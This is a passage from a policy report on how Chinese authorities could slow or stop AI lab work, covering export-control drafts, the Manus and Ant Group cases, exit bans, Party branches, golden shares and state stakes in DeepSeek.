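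Under telecommunications rules, a company that rents out data centre space or sells cloud computing needs a licence from MIIT, so the ministry knows who the commercial operators are. A lab that builds a cluster only for its own researchers does not need that licence, but it still needs land, power and usually a fast network connection. In most cases, the connection comes from China Mobile, China Telecom or China Unicom, which are all state-owned.

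China's state-owned telecom operators run large cloud businesses. If a lab rented chips from China Telecom, officials could learn from the company how many chips the lab used and for how long, and could tell the company to end the contract. They would have less direct control over a cluster owned by Alibaba or the lab itself, although they could still inspect it under the data rules.

Even with power and import records, officials might not know what a cluster was doing. A power meter can show that a data centre is busy, but it cannot reliably distinguish a training run from heavy chatbot use. No publicly known Chinese system requires labs to report large training runs. Import records also miss smuggled chips. The *Financial Times* estimated in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months.

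Officials could quickly shut down a site once they had identified it. Under the Energy Conservation Law, they can order a project that fails mandatory energy standards to stop operating until it meets them. A grid company could also disconnect a data centre within hours, and local authorities cut off power to bitcoin mines in 2021. Without an emergency or an energy violation, the legal basis for disconnecting a data centre would be doubtful, but a state-owned grid company would be unlikely to refuse an instruction from the central government.

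Cutting the power would stop a training run but would not destroy the model. Labs regularly save copies of a model during training so that a hardware failure does not ruin weeks of work. After a shutdown, a lab might lose only the last few hours of progress, and it could resume the run wherever it found enough chips. To prevent the lab from resuming, officials would also have to secure the saved weights or stop the lab from moving them to another site.

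## Controls on exporting models, selling firms and staff travel

A lab that kept its model weights after a shutdown could try to send them to a data centre abroad and resume training there, but China's export controls apply to the transfer. Other powers let officials block the sale of an AI company to foreigners or stop its staff from leaving the country. All of these powers depend on a foreign connection, so none gives officials a direct way to stop a project that a Chinese lab runs in China with Chinese staff and money.

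### Two systems of export control

China controls technology exports through two separate systems. The Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020, covers military goods, nuclear materials and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The older system is based on the Foreign Trade Law and a State Council regulation on technology trade. It includes a catalogue, kept by the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology, of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The AI proposals of October 2026 concern this catalogue.

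| | Export Control Law (dual-use items) | Technology export catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing body | MOFCOM | MOFCOM and provincial commerce departments, with science officials reviewing the technology |
| Trigger | A listed item leaves China or passes to a foreign person or organisation | A listed technology moves from China to another country through trade, investment or cooperation |
| Time limit for officials | 45 working days | 30 working days for permission to negotiate, then 15 for the licence |
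| Usual fine | 5 to 10 times the value of the illegal business | 1 to 5 times the illegal gains |
| Sharing with foreign staff inside China | Counts as export | Does not count by itself |
| Challenge to a refusal | Administrative appeal only, with a final result | Administrative appeal or lawsuit |

Serious violations of either system can also lead to prosecution.

Under the rule on foreign staff, if MOFCOM listed a model's weights as a dual-use item, a company in Hangzhou would need a licence before letting a French engineer in the same office use them. If the weights were instead covered only by the catalogue, the engineer could use them in Hangzhou, but sending them to a colleague in Singapore would be an export.

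The dual-use list mostly covers materials, equipment and specialised technology, and has no general entry for large AI models. However, with the State Council's approval, MOFCOM can impose temporary controls on unlisted technology for up to two years and then extend them. An exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, or officials tell it, that the export may endanger national security. This is probably the quickest legal way to keep a newly discovered dangerous model in China, although the lab's Chinese staff could continue developing it.

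Export controls on dual-use items can take effect immediately. In June 2026 MOFCOM banned exports of dual-use items to ten American entities, with effect from the day of the announcement, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The list of items that need a licence in 2026, 商务部、海关总署's *公布2026年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), appeared on 31 December and took effect the next day. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin reported in August that a new State Council rule had extended the reach of export control, so the system may have grown since then.

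The catalogue has covered some AI since August 2020, when the ministries added technologies such as personalised recommendation. The US government was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok at the time, and the change gave Beijing a say over whether the sale could include the app's algorithm.

### Announcement No. 48

When MOFCOM held its summer talks with AI companies about export limits, the outcome was unclear. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both openness and "controllability" in a July speech. A month later, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

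On 16 October, 商务部、科技部's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement No. 48, proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the ministries had consulted the main companies beforehand.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft entry by entry. A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three conditions:

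- The developer used at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights.
- It ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

A model can meet the parameter condition while falling far below the computing threshold, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, or piece of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. If a model had 2.5 trillion parameters but used 60 billion for each token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, its training would take about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. That is a seventh of the computing threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its size.

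Whether a model meets the top-ten condition depends partly on its competitors, so a model that needed a licence in March could no longer need one in June because better ones had appeared. Labs and officials could also disagree about which rankings count.

The draft doesn't name any models, but the Chinese magazine *South Reviews* lists three with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but the magazine places it in the global top ten.

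The draft would also prohibit exports of models that are offered as a service and were trained on core data, the most sensitive class under the Data Security Law. Those trained on important data would need a licence. It would also prohibit exports of AI that generates malicious code and of high-performance agents made mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

Other agents would need a licence if they met any one of several technical tests. According to *South Reviews*, these include coordinating at least 60 agents at once, breaking a task into at least 20 linked steps, or choosing among at least 200 outside tools, and each test also sets minimum reliability scores. A system that automated AI research could easily coordinate 60 agents at once. A lab could run such a system in China without a licence, but would need one to transfer the underlying technology to a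 foreign partner.

The draft also restricts exports of advanced AI chip designs and of the technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 chips. *South Reviews* notes that finished chips could still be exported freely. A Chinese company could sell processors to a customer in Dubai, for example, but would need a licence to transfer their design.

MOFCOM's spokesperson said the controls were partly for safety, including the need to keep AI under human control. Some entries fit that explanation, especially those on malicious code and finding software vulnerabilities, but the chip entries look more like industrial protection. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia saw the proposal as a response to Western countries' own demands for control over key technologies (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor,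 told Global Times that the catalogue could stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

### Online access and public technology

Most foreign users of Chinese AI would notice no change. The draft does not cover access through an API, app or website, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported. The ministry also exempted online business software and small versions of models that run on users' devices. The American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models, by contrast, targeted use by foreign nationals.

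Whether a lab needs an export licence depends on where the technology goes. When a customer in Brazil queries a model in Hangzhou, the weights stay in China. If the lab instead installs the model on the customer's own servers, the weights leave the country, and the lab would need a licence.

The draft also exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This protects models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that future releases could instead receive automatic licences. MOFCOM's spokesperson said these would basically let companies export as soon as they had reported the export.

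The same fast treatment would apply when Chinese companies build and run their own data centres abroad, have chips made in foreign factories or use foreign resources for joint research. The ministry therefore seems to want to know about these activities without delaying them.

### Releasing a 2.5-trillion-parameter model

The export licence rules are still a draft, but a temporary registration duty has applied since 16 October. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let the technology's owner or controller become foreign. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) can add other cases by notice. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October.

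The lab first has to judge for itself whether the draft covers its model, which it plainly does because of the parameter count. The exemption for public technology does not apply, since the weights become public only when the lab releases them. An open licence would let people in other countries use the model, so the release fits the second case for registration.

The lab then enters its details in MOFCOM's online system, along with the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value of the export. These fields suit a sale to one customer better than the release of a file that anyone can download. But the announcement sets no waiting period and gives no grounds for refusal, so as worded, the lab could register and publish on the same day.

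If the draft became final unchanged, what the lab needed would depend on what it did with the model:

| What the lab does with the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Uses it for research in China | No export control |
| Sells foreign customers access through an API or app | No export control |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on the lab's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
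| Installs the full model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sells the underlying technology to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

An ordinary export licence could take 45 working days across its two stages, and a lab could not hold serious negotiations with a buyer until it had passed the first. Publishing the model's weights would be much quicker, and once the model was in the public domain, officials could no longer control its spread.

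If officials thought the model too dangerous to publish, they would have to act before the release. They could withhold the automatic licence or use the dual-use system's temporary controls. Either step could make it illegal to export the weights, but the lab could still use the model to design its successor.

### The first registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies publicly known to have registered. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster reported that both had registered and had completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) carried the account's post. The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

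AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described the registrations as state approval. This overstates their legal effect, because registration is not a licence. The registrations do suggest that the process was quick for two well-known companies. The state-linked account also reassured others that they could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual", as quoted in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). No company is publicly known to have tried to register a release and failed.

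The public comment period closed on 15 November. As far as is publicly known, the ministries have not issued a final catalogue in the three weeks since, so the temporary registration duty still applies. They could change the thresholds before they finish the catalogue, and the announcement sets no deadline for finishing it.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Beijing's decision to block Meta's purchase of Manus is its best-known intervention in an AI company's plans. The Manus agent, which carries out tasks such as research and web design, attracted wide attention in the spring of 2025. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and Meta announced the purchase in late December.

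Less than two weeks later, on 8 January 2026, MOFCOM said it would work with other departments to examine whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology trade and outbound investment. In March the *Financial Times* reported that officials had barred two of the company's founders from leaving China during the review.

On 27 April, about four months after Meta announced the purchase, the NDRC's foreign investment security review office prohibited it and ordered the parties to undo it. In August, seven to eight months after Meta's announcement, Manus announced that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again.

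The April decision rested on the foreign investment security review system, which the NDRC and MOFCOM run together. The system is based on the Foreign Investment Law and the National Security Law, and the two agencies issued detailed measures for it in December 2020. Investors must report a deal in advance if it would give them control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, including key technologies and important internet services. The review office can also require investors to report a deal.

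Officials have 15 working days to decide whether a deal needs a review and 30 working days for the general review. A special review can take another 60 working days, or longer in complex cases. If officials prohibit an investment that has already gone ahead, the investor must sell the shares or assets and restore the situation before the investment. The law makes the decision final, so Meta could not challenge it in a Chinese court.

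It is less clear how the system applied to the sale of a Singapore-based company to an American buyer. The measures cover foreign investments made in China "directly or indirectly". Officials could argue that Meta was indirectly acquiring a Chinese business because the technology and much of the team had come from China. The brief public decision did not explain this reasoning. Officials had earlier raised possible violations of technology export rules, but the prohibition did not depend on proving one.

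Beijing also had practical leverage over both sides. The founders were Chinese citizens and, if the *Financial Times* was right, could not leave China. Meta's services are blocked in mainland China, but Chinese advertisers pay the company billions of dollars a year to reach customers abroad. A buyer with no business in China and a seller whose founders lived elsewhere would have had less reason to obey.

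The state later closed some of the gaps that the Manus case had exposed. State Council provisions on outbound investment took effect on 1 July, and *South Reviews* explains that they control how AI companies move operations and shares abroad. Announcement No. 48 then required registration when a foreign person or company gains control of the owner of a listed technology. The magazine says the Manus case helped bring about the new export rules.

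The Manus case is strong evidence that Beijing can reverse a foreign purchase even after a company has moved abroad. Officials decided who could own the company's research, but they did not order Manus to stop developing its agent. The company remained in business and continued its research.

### Foreign money

Published law gives officials several ways to limit foreign funding without blocking it altogether. The security review applies to a minority investment if it lets the investor control the company's decisions. The securities regulator's rules bar an overseas listing if the responsible State Council departments find that it may endanger national security. The Cybersecurity Review Measures add another check for platforms with many users.

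*Bloomberg* reported in April 2026 that officials had told several technology companies, including Moonshot, to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. No published rule requires a lab to get permission for every American investment, but a company that ignored the instruction might have trouble listing its shares or registering a chatbot.

In the summer talks, officials warned about restricting funding for start-ups but did not say whether they meant foreign investors, domestic ones or both. A lab that loses an American investor can look for a Chinese one, but it may have to stop large training runs if it loses access to both.

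So far the leading labs have had little trouble raising money in China. *South Reviews* reported that DeepSeek's new funding round had grown to 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion) and that Moonshot planned to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. The restrictions on American money are therefore more likely to change who owns these labs than to stop their work. State-backed investors may also want a say in what a lab studies.

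Smaller companies are more exposed to restrictions on foreign funding. A young lab with an unusual research plan may depend on foreign venture capital because state funds prefer established companies or projects that fit official priorities. If it cannot replace that money, a restriction could end its research without any order to stop.

### Travel and exit bans

China's published laws allow officials to stop some AI researchers from leaving the country, but they do not ban all AI researchers from travelling abroad. The Exit and Entry Administration Law lets State Council departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving if their departure may endanger national security or interests. It also bars criminal suspects from leaving, along with people whom a court has ordered to stay because of an unresolved civil case.

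The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, lets the Ministry of State Security bar a citizen from leaving China for a set period if the person may endanger national security or cause major harm to national interests while abroad. The ministry does not need to prove a crime to do this. If a provincial state security office suspects someone of espionage, it can also have border officials stop that person.

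State secrets law requires people whose jobs give them access to state secrets to get approval before traveling abroad, and restrictions can continue for a time after they leave the job. If the government classified a lab's training methods as secret, it could bring the engineers who knew them under these rules. Without such a classification, most staff at private AI companies would remain formally free to travel.

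Some people who work in AI have faced travel limits that are not in any published rule. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans before leaving and describe their meetings when they returned. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that foreign governments might detain them.

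*The Information* reported the following month that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. It is unclear whether officials ordered this or the company chose to do it. The answer affects the employees' legal options. They could challenge a formal exit ban as an administrative decision, but if the company held their passports on its own initiative, they would have to take the dispute to the company. Either way, complaining could hurt their careers.

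An exit ban can begin as soon as border officials receive the instruction, which makes it one of the fastest measures available against an individual. The person may learn of it only at the airport. A researcher under an exit ban can still work in China, and may have fewer chances to leave for a foreign employer.

Limits on staff travel can slow research. Scientists learn about failed experiments and unpublished methods from conversations at conferences, and foreign researchers may hesitate to join a company whose staff cannot travel. Labs that train models abroad may need to send engineers to the data centre when a cluster fails. Remote access can replace some of these trips, but it makes repairs and close cooperation harder.

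Keeping key people in China also gives officials some control over work in other countries. If a founder in Beijing directs a training run in Malaysia, officials can demand that the founder stop it. They would have much less leverage if the founder and the whole team had moved to Singapore. The reported travel bans on the Manus founders suggest that officials understand this advantage.

### Effects on research inside China

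These controls make it harder for models, companies and researchers to leave China. That may strengthen domestic research in the short term, because a lab that cannot sell itself to Meta has to grow under its existing owners or find a Chinese buyer, and an engineer who cannot move abroad may stay with the same team. But the controls could also discourage ambitious founders from starting companies in China.

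The clearest risk to research is that Chinese labs could no longer release their models openly. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article, argues that Beijing has not cut off the supply of open models but has made clear that it can. If officials began refusing automatic licences, foreign start-ups would lose access to new Chinese weights. Chinese universities and smaller labs could lose access too, because a lab cannot easily publish weights across China without also making them available abroad.

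A refusal would therefore slow people who build on other companies' models more than it would slow the developer. Moonshot could keep improving a closed Kimi model and sell access to it worldwide. It might earn more, because customers could no longer run the model on their own computers.

Export controls could apply to a training run mainly when a lab rents foreign data centres, because it has to send its software, and perhaps an earlier model's weights, there. The draft offers automatic licences for data centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves, but the ministry's explanation did not expressly include rented ones. A lab could argue that it is using foreign resources for joint research, or that it is not exporting anything because no other company may use its technology. MOFCOM could reject both arguments and require an ordinary licence.

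If the ministry then refused the licence, the lab could not lawfully start the run abroad. It could still carry out the same run in China if it found enough chips there.

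## Party oversight, state shares and informal instructions

If a private lab trains a model in China on chips it already owns, it needs no licence that officials could withhold. Officials can still put pressure on its staff, owners and managers through Party organisations, state shareholdings, private meetings and investigations of individuals, usually without publishing a decision. These channels leave few records, so much of the evidence comes from company registers and press reports.

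### Party organisations in companies

The Communist Party's charter requires any company with at least three full Party members to form a Party organisation. About one in eleven Chinese adults belongs to the Party, so a lab with 200 employees almost certainly has enough members. It would normally form a branch, because a full committee generally requires at least 100 Party members.

Article 18 of the Company Law, in the version that took effect on 1 July 2024, requires companies to have Party organisations as the Party's charter provides. A company must also give its Party organisation what it needs for its activities, such as time and a place to meet. The article does not give the organisation a vote on company business, and the law sets no specific penalty for a company without a Party organisation.

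A Party committee has much more power in a state-owned company. The Party charter gives it a leading role, and Article 170 of the Company Law has it study and discuss major business decisions. Party rules require this discussion before the board or managers decide. The Party secretary is usually also the chairman. At China Mobile, for example, the Party committee could reject a plan for a new training cluster before the board voted on it.

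Under the Party charter, the Party organisation in a private company is supposed to carry out Party policy, guide and supervise the company in obeying the law, lead the trade union and promote the company's healthy development. A Party branch at Moonshot could object to a research project, but the board would have no legal duty to agree. Article 170 covers only companies that the state wholly owns or controls, so a small state shareholding does not bring a lab under the article. AI laboratories at public universities differ because the Higher Education Law puts university presidents under the Party committee's leadership.

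By the Party's count, 73% of private companies had Party organisations at the end of 2017. Less is known about what these organisations do in AI companies. CSET's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* describes industry alliances that broker agreements to bring Party officials and committees into the governance of their private members. One alliance in Guangzhou arranged several agreements between private and state-owned members. In April 2018, after regulators closed a ByteDance app over vulgar content, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, promised to strengthen Party work there.

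No Party organisation is publicly known to have stopped a training run or research project at a private AI lab. These organisations are probably most useful to officials as a source of information. A branch secretary who works as an engineer, for example, might know about an internal model months before any regulator. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), which advises the US Congress, concluded that the Party was expanding its channels into companies both to see more of what they did and to control them. It also noted that the government does not, in principle, need such channels to intervene.

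### Golden shares

A golden share is a small state stake, often about 1%, with special rights over a company's decisions. The Party proposed such shares in 2013 for state media companies that were taking in private money. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to the NZ Herald.

The buyer is often the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC set up. The best-documented purchases are in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba:

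| Unit | Date | State buyer | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing ByteDance Technology (now Beijing Douyin Information Service) | Late April 2021 | A unit of the China Internet Investment Fund | 1%; an official, Wu Shugang, joined the board |
| Youku Film and Television (Alibaba) | September 2022 | An investment company of Zhejiang Media Group | 1%; Jin Jun, a manager from the media group, joined the board |
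| Guangzhou Lujiao (Alibaba) | December 2022 | A unit of the China Internet Investment Fund | 1% |

The ByteDance details come from the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*, and the Alibaba details come from Sawt Beirut. The *Financial Times* dated the Guangzhou purchase slightly later, to 4 January 2023. According to The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*, ByteDance had reportedly agreed to sell the stake in late 2019, well before the registration. The article also cites a report that Wu Shugang has a say over business strategy.

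Angela Zhang, a legal scholar quoted in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, said that the investments in ByteDance and the social media company Sina had let the government appoint a director and veto important decisions. Such a veto could block the budget for a new cluster. It would be less useful against a training run that the board had already approved or that managers could start without asking it.

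The share's effect also depends on which company in the group issued it. A ByteDance structure chart described by Fortune (2023) shows the state's 1% in the Douyin unit, which is linked to the parent only by contracts. TikTok's *Myth vs. Fact*, written to reassure American lawmakers, explains the share as a condition for media licences in China and says no government official sits on the parent's board. TikTok had an interest in playing down the state's role, but the structure chart supports its account of where the share is. If the parent or another subsidiary pays for AI research, Wu Shugang may have no formal vote on it.

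The Guangzhou unit looks more relevant because its registered business is mainly "research and experimentation". But the *Financial Times* linked both Alibaba purchases to control over content on the Youku video service and the UCWeb browser. No golden share is publicly known to have stopped AI research.

Not every state investment comes with such rights. The same fund bought into the facial recognition company SenseTime and many other start-ups, and BNN Bloomberg (2021) called the direct appointment of a government director at a private technology firm highly unusual. Companies can also bargain over which state investor holds the share. Tencent, for instance, wanted any golden share to go to an investor from its home city of Shenzhen rather than to the Beijing fund.

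### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek has acquired several state shareholders, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, retains firm control of the company. He supplied around 20 billion of the about 50 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round in June 2026. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, notes earlier speculation that a state chip fund would probably lead the investment.

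The national AI fund appeared in DeepSeek's company register in July with a 0.28% stake (证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026)). After the second round, the fund held 0.3925% and Liang Wenfeng directly held 25.6% (川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026)). The fund has formal voting rights, but no public record shows that it has a veto or a board seat.

China Mobile and China Telecom hold about 1.3% and 0.5% of DeepSeek through a partnership that owns 17.3% of the lab. They do not control the partnership, because its managing partner is a company 99% owned by Liang Wenfeng, according to registration records cited in 杨 (2026), *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. People close to the deal said DeepSeek vetted its investors and left them almost no room to negotiate terms. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

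These terms would make it hard for state shareholders to stop a project by voting, but those shareholders may have more influence outside shareholder meetings. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors, and a lab that expects to need more money has a reason to listen to them. But Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in work that made its models more intelligent, so he would probably resist a request to stop such work for as long as he could.

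### Summonses and unwritten guidance

Data and cybersecurity laws authorize some regulatory summonses (*yuetan*), but agencies also summon companies without citing a specific power. Officials can arrange a meeting within a day, without first finishing an investigation.

On 13 April 2021, for example, the market regulator, the CAC and the tax authority summoned 34 internet companies and gave them a month to examine and correct their conduct. Three days earlier the market regulator had fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its dominant market position, so the companies could see what they risked by ignoring the instruction. Many soon published promises to comply.

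A summons is hard to challenge in court. China's Supreme People's Court excludes "administrative guidance" from administrative lawsuits, so an agency can argue that it only gave advice. A company would have a better case if officials had imposed a definite duty with consequences for refusal, but it would need proof of what they said.

Officials can also give instructions by telephone or in private meetings. People in Chinese finance call this "window guidance", after the central bank's practice of telling banks informally how much to lend. The reported instructions to avoid certain Nvidia chips worked in a similar way.

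An early informal instruction on AI came in February 2023, when *Nikkei Asia* reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT on their platforms. It also reported that technology companies would have to report to regulators before launching similar services of their own. Officials had thus informally imposed a check before launch about six months before the generative AI measures, which took effect in August, required one.

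Officials could use the same method on research, for example by asking a lab to postpone a training run until the government had studied the risks. The exemption for internal models would not prevent such a request. The lab would have no legal duty to obey, but its managers would know that the same government decides on its chip imports, chatbot registration and stock market listing.

Unwritten instructions are also easy to misunderstand. If an official asks a lab to be "careful" with automated research, one manager may close the project and another may only add a safety review. The lab may not know when the restriction ends or whether its competitors got the same request.

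### Pressure on executives

Officials can pressure an executive personally instead of acting against the company. The measures they can use depend on the executive's position and what they suspect the executive of doing.

| Measure | Whom it can reach | Who decides | Usual maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party discipline | Party members, including those at private companies | Party discipline bodies | Penalties range from a warning to expulsion |
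| Supervisory detention (*liuzhi*) | Officials and managers of state companies or public institutes; private citizens suspected of bribing them or joining in their crimes | Supervisory commissions, which share offices with the Party's discipline bodies | Six months, longer in some serious cases |
| Criminal detention | Anyone whom the police suspect of a crime | Police or state security bodies | 37 days before prosecutors must decide on arrest |
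| Residential surveillance at a designated place | Suspects in state security or terrorism cases, among others | Police or state security bodies | Six months |

The director of a state-backed AI institute can therefore be subjected to more of these measures than the founder of a private lab. A founder who is not a Party member faces no Party discipline, and supervisors can detain him only if they suspect a connection with bribery or an official's crime. But private companies deal with officials over land, subsidies and public contracts, so investigators may find such a connection if they look for one.

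None of these measures lists dangerous research as a reason. Officials would have to find another suspected offence, and a court might later reject it. In the meantime, supervisory detention has few outside checks, because the detainee has no right to see a lawyer until the case passes to prosecutors.

The detention of Bao Fan shows how much losing one person can hurt a company. Bao founded China Renaissance, an investment bank that advised many Chinese technology companies. In February 2023 the bank announced that it could not reach him, and ten days later it said he was cooperating with an investigation. He resigned a year later, and media reports said the authorities released him in August 2025. The bank continued to operate, but trading in its shares stopped for more than a year.

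Detaining a founder who chooses his lab's research projects could hurt the lab more than detaining a bank's founder would hurt the bank. But the lab's engineers could still finish a planned training run without him unless somebody told them to stop. Threatening to detain him is therefore probably more useful to officials than detaining him, because while free he can order the whole team to stop.

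### The Party commissions

A halt that covered several stages of AI work would need somebody to coordinate the ministries. Two Party commissions could do this.

The March 2023 reorganisation of the Party and government created the Central Science and Technology Commission. The commission sets the main direction of science policy, decides on major national research projects and coordinates civilian and military science. MOST serves as its office. If the commission decided that automated AI research was too risky, MOST could stop funding such research in national projects, and MIIT could add it to the list of projects that need expert re-examination.

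Xi Jinping chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and the CAC serves as its office. The commission grew out of a smaller leadership group formed in 2014. It also has a formal legal role in approving cybersecurity reviews that agencies start themselves.

A Party commission cannot itself impose an administrative fine or revoke a licence, so ministries would have to enforce its decisions under their own laws or through informal pressure. But a company would find it harder to play one ministry off against another once both had received the same instruction. The company could sue a ministry over a formal decision, but the law on administrative lawsuits does not cover Party bodies such as the commission.

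The commissions rarely publish their decisions, and neither is publicly known to have ordered a private AI lab to stop a research project. They can act quickly if senior leaders already agree, but coordination could take months if leaders disagree about whether addressing a risk is worth the economic cost.

### Ant Group

The most important case of informal pressure on a private technology company is Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma founded alongside Alibaba. In autumn 2020, Ant was about to raise more than $34 billion by listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale in history. The securities regulator cleared the Shanghai listing on 21 October.

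Three days later, Jack Ma told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. Many of the officials he criticised were in the audience or had spoken at the event. The listing collapsed ten days after his speech.

| Date | What happened | Formal legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2020 | Jack Ma gives his speech | None needed |
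| 31 October 2020 | A State Council committee on financial stability calls for stricter supervision of financial technology | Policy statement |
| 2 November 2020 | Four regulators summon Jack Ma and two Ant executives; two of them publish draft rules on online lending | No published finding against Ant; the draft had no legal force |
| 3 November 2020 | The Shanghai exchange suspends the listing, and Ant halts the Hong Kong one | Exchange and securities rules on major changes before a listing |
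| 26 December 2020 | Regulators summon Ant again and set out five demands | No formal penalty |
| 12 April 2021 | After another summons, Ant agrees to become a financial holding company | Rules on financial holding companies from 2020; the full plan is unpublished |
| 7 January 2023 | Ant announces that Jack Ma will give up control, cutting his voting rights from over 50% to about 6% | An agreement among shareholders, according to Ant |
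| 7 July 2023 | Regulators fine Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan (about $985 million) | Penalty decisions under financial laws |

The exchange had a written rule to rely on. The exchange named the summons and the changing regulatory environment as major events that might leave Ant unable to meet the conditions for listing. It thus treated an informal meeting, which regulators had held a day earlier, as a legal reason to suspend the share sale. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the sale.

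The regulators also had a serious financial concern. Ant arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan in consumer loans but kept only about 2% on its own books, so banks and other investors carried most of the risk. The draft rules would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they offered jointly with banks. The speech probably did more to affect the timing and severity of the response than to create the underlying dispute.

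Jack Ma did not appear in public again until 20 January 2021, when he spoke to rural teachers by video. No authority announced that it had detained him or charged him with a crime.

The Ant case is strong evidence that top leaders can stop a private company's most important plan within days, even after a regulator has approved it. The restructuring was much slower, and the final fines came two years and eight months after the speech. Ant kept running its Alipay payment service throughout, and regulators did not order its engineers to stop their research.

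Ant's listing was easy to stop because the company could not sell its shares without the exchange's permission, whereas training a model requires no such permission. DeepSeek and Moonshot both want to list, however, so they would still have reason to remember how quickly Ant's approved share sale was halted.

### Evidence that the state usually persuades and pays

The Ant case can give a misleading picture of how the state ordinarily deals with AI companies. Cheng and Lim (2025) argue in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* that the government usually acts as a minority investor, funder and customer, and gives companies considerable freedom.

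The study covers the 15 companies that China's Ministry of Science and Technology named as "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. Its ownership data, current as of 16 December 2024, were collected by hand from company reports, websites and government announcements. It also draws on company constitutions, policy documents, procurement contracts and interviews with a few people in the industry.

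The state's average stake in these companies was 6.17%. The average falls to 3.6% without the video surveillance company Hikvision, which was 41.6% state-owned. Ten of the companies had no recorded state ownership.

Minority shares can bring influence over research. In 2012, a subsidiary of China Mobile agreed to invest in the speech technology company iFlytek in exchange for a board seat. iFlytek also created a strategy committee to advise on research priorities and major investments, with at least one member nominated by the subsidiary. The subsidiary promised not to increase its shareholding without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders, so it could argue for a change in research but not impose one.

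Local governments mostly use money to encourage companies to follow national policy. Shenzhen set aside up to 500 million yuan a year to support AI research and model training. Some cities also relax their rules to attract companies. Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis in 2022, before China had national legislation on liability for accidents. Company founders also help shape policy. Baidu's Robin Li used his seat on a national advisory body to lobby for rules that favoured self-driving cars.

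Procurement contracts give the state control over particular projects. A railway police contract required the facial recognition company Yitu to hand over its custom source code, keep no copies and delete the government's data. Huawei accepted similar limits on data in a contract for Sichuan province's government cloud. Officials could direct a supplier's work through such terms or stop it by ending the contract. They would have much less influence over a lab that earns its money from private customers.

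Cheng and Lim's sample does not include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax. They counted shares in the listed parent or, if there was none, the main operating company, so a golden share in an Alibaba subsidiary does not appear in the average. They write that the state owns shares in only three of the companies, but their table lists five. The table shows no state ownership of SenseTime, although the CAC's fund had earlier invested in it, so either the fund had sold its shares or the table missed them.

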